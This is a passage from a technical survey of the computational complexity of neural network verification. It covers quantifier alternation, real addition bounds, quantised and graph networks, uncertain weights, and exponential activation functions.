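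∃z ∀b ∃u ∃v : (b ≥ ½ or (u = x and v = z)) and (b ≤ ½ or (u = z and v = y)) and D_{j−1}(u, v).

If b is below ½, the pair (u, v) must be (x, z), and if b is above ½, it must be (z, y). At b = ½ any pair is allowed, which is harmless because the ∀ player can choose another b.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can check all these conditions. For the first bracket it computes

min(max(½ − b, 0), |u − x| + |v − z|),

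which is 0 exactly when the bracket holds. It treats the other conditions similarly and subtracts all the results from 1, so the output reaches 1 only if every condition holds. With x = 1 and ten steps, the question "∃y D₁₀(1, y)" has 21 blocks, and the only y that works is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. With twenty steps it has 41 blocks, and y needs more than a million binary digits. An algorithm with polynomial memory cannot write such a number down, so the method for finite alphabets fails.

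### Bounds for real addition

Bounds on the complexity of deciding sentences of real addition with any number of quantifier blocks have been known since the 1970s. Ferrante and Rackoff obtained their upper bound by eliminating one quantifier at a time. To eliminate ∃x, they solve every equation and inequality for x, which gives a list of thresholds. The truth of the formula can change only at a threshold, so it is enough to test the midpoint of every pair of thresholds (including each threshold paired with itself), one value below all of them and one above.

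Each elimination raises the largest constant to at most its 14th power. For a sentence of length n, it is therefore enough to try fractions whose numerators and denominators have at most 2^(cn) bits, for some constant c. This puts real addition in EXPSPACE, the class of questions decidable with exponential memory. The bound also applies to questions about ReLU networks on a bounded box, because each one translates into a sentence of real addition of similar length.

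In *Super-exponential Complexity* (1974), Fischer and Rabin proved that, for some constant c > 0, every decision procedure for real addition, even a nondeterministic one, takes more than 2^(cn) steps on some sentence of each sufficiently large length n. Bruss's *On Time-space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (1978) added a trade-off under which procedures that save memory need still more time. Berman's *The complexity of logical theories* (1980) showed that real addition is complete for the class of problems decidable in exponential time with a linear number of alternations by alternating machines, which may make both existential and universal guesses.

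These lower bounds concern arbitrary sentences, but a ReLU network can express fewer conditions. Its output is continuous, so "the output is at least t" cannot define a strict inequality such as x < y. An exponential lower bound still seems to hold for ReLU networks. The following argument is not in any of these papers, and no referee has checked it.

Take the problem of tiling a grid with sides of length 2ⁿ, given s kinds of tile, rules for which tiles may be neighbours, and the tile in one corner. This problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. We can write a tiling row by row as a single number y between 0 and 1 in base s + 2, using only the digits 1 to s. Now replace D₀ in the construction above by the relation

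R₀(y, w): (s + 2)y − w is one of the numbers 1, …, s, and w ≤ (s + 1)/(s + 2).

R₀ removes the first digit of y and leaves w. The same recursion gives relations R_j that remove 2^j digits at once, with formulas whose size grows only linearly with j.

The ∃ player chooses y. The ∀ player uses 2n bits to name a cell and also picks one of its neighbours, and the ∃ player uses the relations R_j to skip to the digits of both cells. The network checks that the two tiles fit. If the ∀ player chooses a value other than 0 or 1 for a bit, the ∃ player rounds it. All conditions are equations or weak inequalities, which a ReLU network can express. The number of quantifier blocks grows linearly with n.

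Verification with real inputs and a growing number of blocks would thus be NEXP-hard and in EXPSPACE, so it would be outside PSPACE unless PSPACE equals NEXP. The version with a finite alphabet is PSPACE-complete. For a fixed number of blocks, the two versions are at the same level of the hierarchy.

### When the arithmetic is finite

Computers evaluate networks using numbers that have a limited number of bits, and they round after each operation. A fixed-point format with b bits, f of them after the point, represents the numbers n/2^f for integers n with −2^(b−1) ≤ n < 2^(b−1). With b = 8 and f = 4, these run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Floating-point formats instead store a sign, a significand and an exponent.

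In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) classify reachability for three types of network. Rational networks compute exactly. Quantised networks store their weights in the format that the computation uses. Dynamically quantised networks have exact rational weights and a separately specified format in which to run them. The conditions on inputs and outputs are either linear inequalities or bit-vector formulas, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to numbers bit by bit and test the results for equality.

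| Type of network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | not considered |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

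For a quantised network, the input itself is a certificate for both kinds of condition. Its coordinates use the same format as the weights, so each is about as long as a weight, and evaluating the network takes polynomial time. NP-hardness follows from the usual reduction from 3-SAT, which needs only simple constants such as 0, ½ and 1.

In dynamic quantisation, the width of the number format is written in binary as part of the instance. A width of one million takes only 20 bits to write, but every number in that format has a million bits. An input to the network can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance, and so too long to serve as a certificate.

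Bit-vector conditions can use all these bits. For example, a network on 8-bit whole numbers might return x and y = 2x for a nonnegative input x. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left, so comparing x with y bit by bit compares each bit of x with its neighbour. Suppose x and y must have no 1 in the same place, and their 1s must together fill exactly the six lowest places. The lowest bit of y is 0, so the lowest bit of x must be 1. The next bit of y is then 1, so the next bit of x must be 0, and so on. The only solution is x = 00010101, or 21.

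The same technique can store a whole computation in a wider format. The bits at each position of several long numbers together hold one state of a machine, and the comparison forces each state to follow from the one before. With exponentially many positions, the numbers can describe an exponentially long computation that uses polynomial memory. This is the basic reason for PSPACE-hardness, which Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021.

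For the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues build an automaton that also reads the inputs and outputs from the lowest bit upwards. It guesses the activation pattern at the start, keeps a counter for the bit position and a carry for each sum, and compares the signs of the sums with the pattern at the end. The carries do not grow with the width, so polynomial memory is enough even if the automaton takes exponentially many steps.

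The question has the form "there is an input", without alternation. Alternation appears if we look for the automaton's run by halving. A run of 2^j steps from state s to state s′ exists exactly when there is a middle state such that, for both halves, a run of 2^(j−1) steps exists. This is the recursion used for D_j, with states in place of real numbers. One quantifier over an exponentially long number can therefore replace polynomially many alternating blocks over short strings.

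The automaton does not work for general floating-point arithmetic, because adding two numbers requires shifting one of them by the difference of their exponents. If the exponents can be large, the automaton has to store exponentially many bits. Guessing the entire input still takes only exponential time, which gives an upper bound of NEXP. The exact class is open.

Some proofs for dynamically quantised networks are incomplete for very wide formats. In these formats, a weight of 1/3 has exponentially many bits after rounding, and each bit of its product with an equally long input can depend on many earlier bits of both. The automaton proof treats each bit of a product as depending only on the same position and a carry, which is correct for multiplication by a short constant but not in general. The proof of the NP bound for linear conditions assumes that rounding the network takes polynomial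 time, and it uses a bound on solutions of exact linear programs without tracking rounding errors. These objections do not affect networks that are already quantised.

The complexity rises from NP to PSPACE only when the conditions are bit-level and the width is written in binary. Alsmann and colleagues write that many readers took the 2021 result to mean that quantisation causes the rise, and they attribute it to the richer conditions. But their table shows that rich conditions are not enough, because bit-vector verification of quantised networks is NP-complete. With 8-bit or 32-bit hardware, we can write the width as a string of 8 or 32 marks, which puts the question back in NP. If such a question has k input blocks, it is in Σ_k^P by definition.

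### Graphs as inputs

For networks that take graphs as input, verification can be PSPACE-complete even with short numbers. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers at each node of a graph, and each layer computes a node's new list from its old list and the sum of its neighbours' lists. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) ask whether every graph whose starting node satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies a second set of inequalities. In one of their examples, the graph is a social network, and the property is that the neural network flags as a bot every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute.

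The width of the numbers cannot be the cause here, because the instance gives it in unary. The counterexample, however, can be exponentially large. If each node may have four neighbours, as a carbon atom does, and the network has ten layers, the output can depend on a tree with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 nodes at its lowest level.

Sälzer and colleagues search for a counterexample with a tableau, a procedure that guesses the values at a node, creates its neighbours and passes them the remaining conditions. The search needs only polynomial memory because it can explore one branch at a time and then discard it. It can be seen as a game in which one player chooses the values at all neighbours of a node and the other picks which neighbour to inspect next. Each layer adds such a pair of moves. Unlike the layer quantifiers of a ReLU network, these moves cannot in general be merged, because the graph is unknown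 and each layer brings in new parts of it.

### When the weights are unknown

So far, each node has multiplied its inputs by known constants. If the weights are also unknown, a node multiplies two unknowns, and real addition can no longer express the network. Such questions arise when hardware stores the weights inaccurately. Wurm formulates the attacker's question as

∃θ ∈ W ∃x ∈ A : N_θ(x) ∈ B,

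where θ lists the weights, W allows each weight to vary within its own interval, and B describes the unsafe outputs. Both quantifiers are existential, so the prefix is a single block, as in ordinary reachability.

The right class here is ∃ℝ, which contains the questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE. The question is in ∃ℝ because we can write it as such a system, with a variable for each weight, input and node value and an equation for each node. Wurm proves that it is also ∃ℝ-hard, even for networks in which every node returns its weighted sum. When the weights are known, reachability for these networks is a linear program.

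His reduction starts from a problem with variables ξ₁, ξ₂, … whose values lie in given intervals between ½ and 2. Each constraint has the form ξ_a + ξ_b = ξ_c or ξ_a · ξ_b = 1. Deciding whether a solution exists is ∃ℝ-complete. The network has one input, fixed at 1. For each variable ξ_i, an uncertain weight p_i connects the input to a node v_i, so v_i = p_i. A sum constraint becomes the linear output condition v_a + v_b = v_c.

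The constraint ξ_a · ξ_b = 1 needs one more weight q, with the same interval as ξ_b. The network uses q on two connections, from v_a to a new node m and from the input to a new node o. Thus

m = q · v_a and o = q.

The output conditions o = v_b and m = 1 then say that q = ξ_b and ξ_a · ξ_b = 1.

For example, let ξ₁ lie between 1.6 and 1.65 and ξ₂ between 0.6 and 0.65, with the constraints ξ₁ · ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₁ = ξ₂ + 1. A third variable, with ξ₃ · ξ₃ = 1, supplies the number 1. The weights p₁ = 1.6 and p₂ = 0.6 satisfy the sum constraint, but the condition on o forces q = 0.6, which gives m = 0.96. With p₁ = 1.625 and p₂ = 0.625, m is about 1.016. The only solution is ξ₂ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, with ξ₁ about 1.618.

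The only fault that makes this network unsafe therefore has irrational weights, although every number in the instance is rational. The certificate argument for NP fails here because it relies on linear programs having a short rational solution whenever they have any solution. A quadratic equation still describes this solution briefly, but for larger systems no known kind of certificate is always short and quick to check.

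The reduction depends on using q twice. If the two connections had independent weights with the same interval, we could take v₁ = 1.6 and v₂ = 0.6, with weight 0.6 on the connection to o and 0.625 on the connection to m. Then o = v₂ and m = 1, although 1.6 · 0.6 is not 1. Shared weights are normal in practice. A convolutional layer applies the same stored weights at many places in an image, so a memory fault in one weight changes every use of it.

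The problem remains hard at higher precision, even if each weight may deviate by at most P^(−c), where P is the number of weights and c is any constant fixed in advance. The reduction also works with ReLU nodes, since all the values in it are positive. For ReLU networks, deciding whether the network is safe for all permitted weights and inputs is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems.

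Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size encoding as a mixed-integer linear program exists unless ∃ℝ = NP. He also writes that uncertain weights make verification "strictly harder", which holds only if ∃ℝ ≠ NP, an unproved assumption. The result does not apply to bit flips in digital memory, because the corrupted weights have short binary descriptions. An algorithm can guess them together with an activation pattern and solve a linear program, so the question is in NP.

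Wurm leaves three cases open. One is the attacker's question when every weight occurs on a single connection and has its own interval. The hardness still holds if the instance can also impose linear equations between weights, because these can force two weights to be equal. Another open case is the safety question for networks without ReLU nodes, since his proof for safety uses ReLU nodes to combine several conditions into one.

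His third open case has only one uncertain weight, θ. For ReLU networks, the short argument sketched here appears to settle it, although it is not in his paper and nobody has reviewed it. An algorithm first guesses the activation pattern. This leaves a system that is linear in the inputs and node values, with θ in some of the coefficients. As in the proof that short inputs suffice, some of the inequalities can be turned into equations, and the algorithm guesses which ones. Cramer's rule then expresses every variable as a quotient of polynomials in θ of polynomial degree. The remaining conditions are polynomial inequalities in θ alone, and the algorithm can check in polynomial time whether they have a common solution.

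The question is therefore in NP, and it is NP-hard because the uncertain weight may have no effect on the output. The same argument works for any fixed number of uncertain weights, since algorithms can solve polynomial systems with a fixed number of unknowns in polynomial time. The complexity rises from NP to ∃ℝ only if the number of uncertain weights grows with the network.

### A product outside the network

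A nonlinear condition does not always lead out of the hierarchy. Someone who sees a network's output may want to reconstruct the input. Wurm asks whether any two permitted inputs with outputs in B are within a distance δ of each other, which would mean that such an output reveals the input almost exactly. For Euclidean distance, a counterexample must satisfy

(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + (x_n − x_n′)² > δ²,

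which contains products of unknowns. The question is still coNP-complete.

Once we guess the activation patterns for the two inputs, the possible pairs form a polyhedron. The sum of squares is convex, so if it is bounded on the polyhedron, it takes its largest value at a corner, whose coordinates have polynomial bit length. If it is unbounded, a direction of polynomial bit length proves this. The certificate consists of the patterns and that corner or direction. With the patterns fixed, the only nonlinearity is one convex inequality at the end. When the weights are unknown, the products occur inside the network, and each layer can multiply the results of the previous one, building up complicated polynomials.

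### Smooth activation functions

With activation functions other than ReLU, a network can multiply unknowns even if its weights are fixed. Suppose a node returns the square of its sum. Then

ab = ½((a + b)² − a² − b²),

so three squaring nodes compute a product. A single one can already force an irrational input: for x between 0 and 1, the output (x + ½)² equals 5/4 only at x = (√5 − 1)/2. Wurm reports from his earlier work that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for all nonlinear polynomial activation functions and for the usual sigmoidal ones. For polynomials it is also in ∃ℝ, because polynomial equations describe each node.

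Sigmoidal functions involve the exponential function e^z, so polynomial equations do not suffice. The standard sigmoid is e^z/(e^z + 1). Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show that for networks with such functions it is unknown whether any algorithm can always decide verification, however long it runs. They allow ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and

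NLReLU(x) = ln(max(x, 0) + 1).

An algorithm for these networks exists exactly when one exists for all statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether the second algorithm exists, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

NLReLU shows how networks can express this arithmetic. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be its values at nonnegative inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃. The linear condition y₁ + y₂ = y₃ then means that

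(x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) = x₃ + 1,

because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. The function also links x + 1 to e^y, so a network can express both products and exponentials.

Counting alternations does not help settle decidability. Every formula in this arithmetic is equivalent to one with only existential quantifiers, although that formula may be much longer. Ordinary verification questions, which have one existential block, are therefore decidable if and only if statements with many alternations are.

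The difficulty disappears if an approximate answer is enough. Isac and colleagues cite a theorem that reachability with an error tolerance ε is NP-complete for Lipschitz-continuous activation functions, such as ReLU and the sigmoid. For these functions, a small change in the input changes the output by a bounded amount, so an input rounded to polynomially many digits can serve as a certificate.
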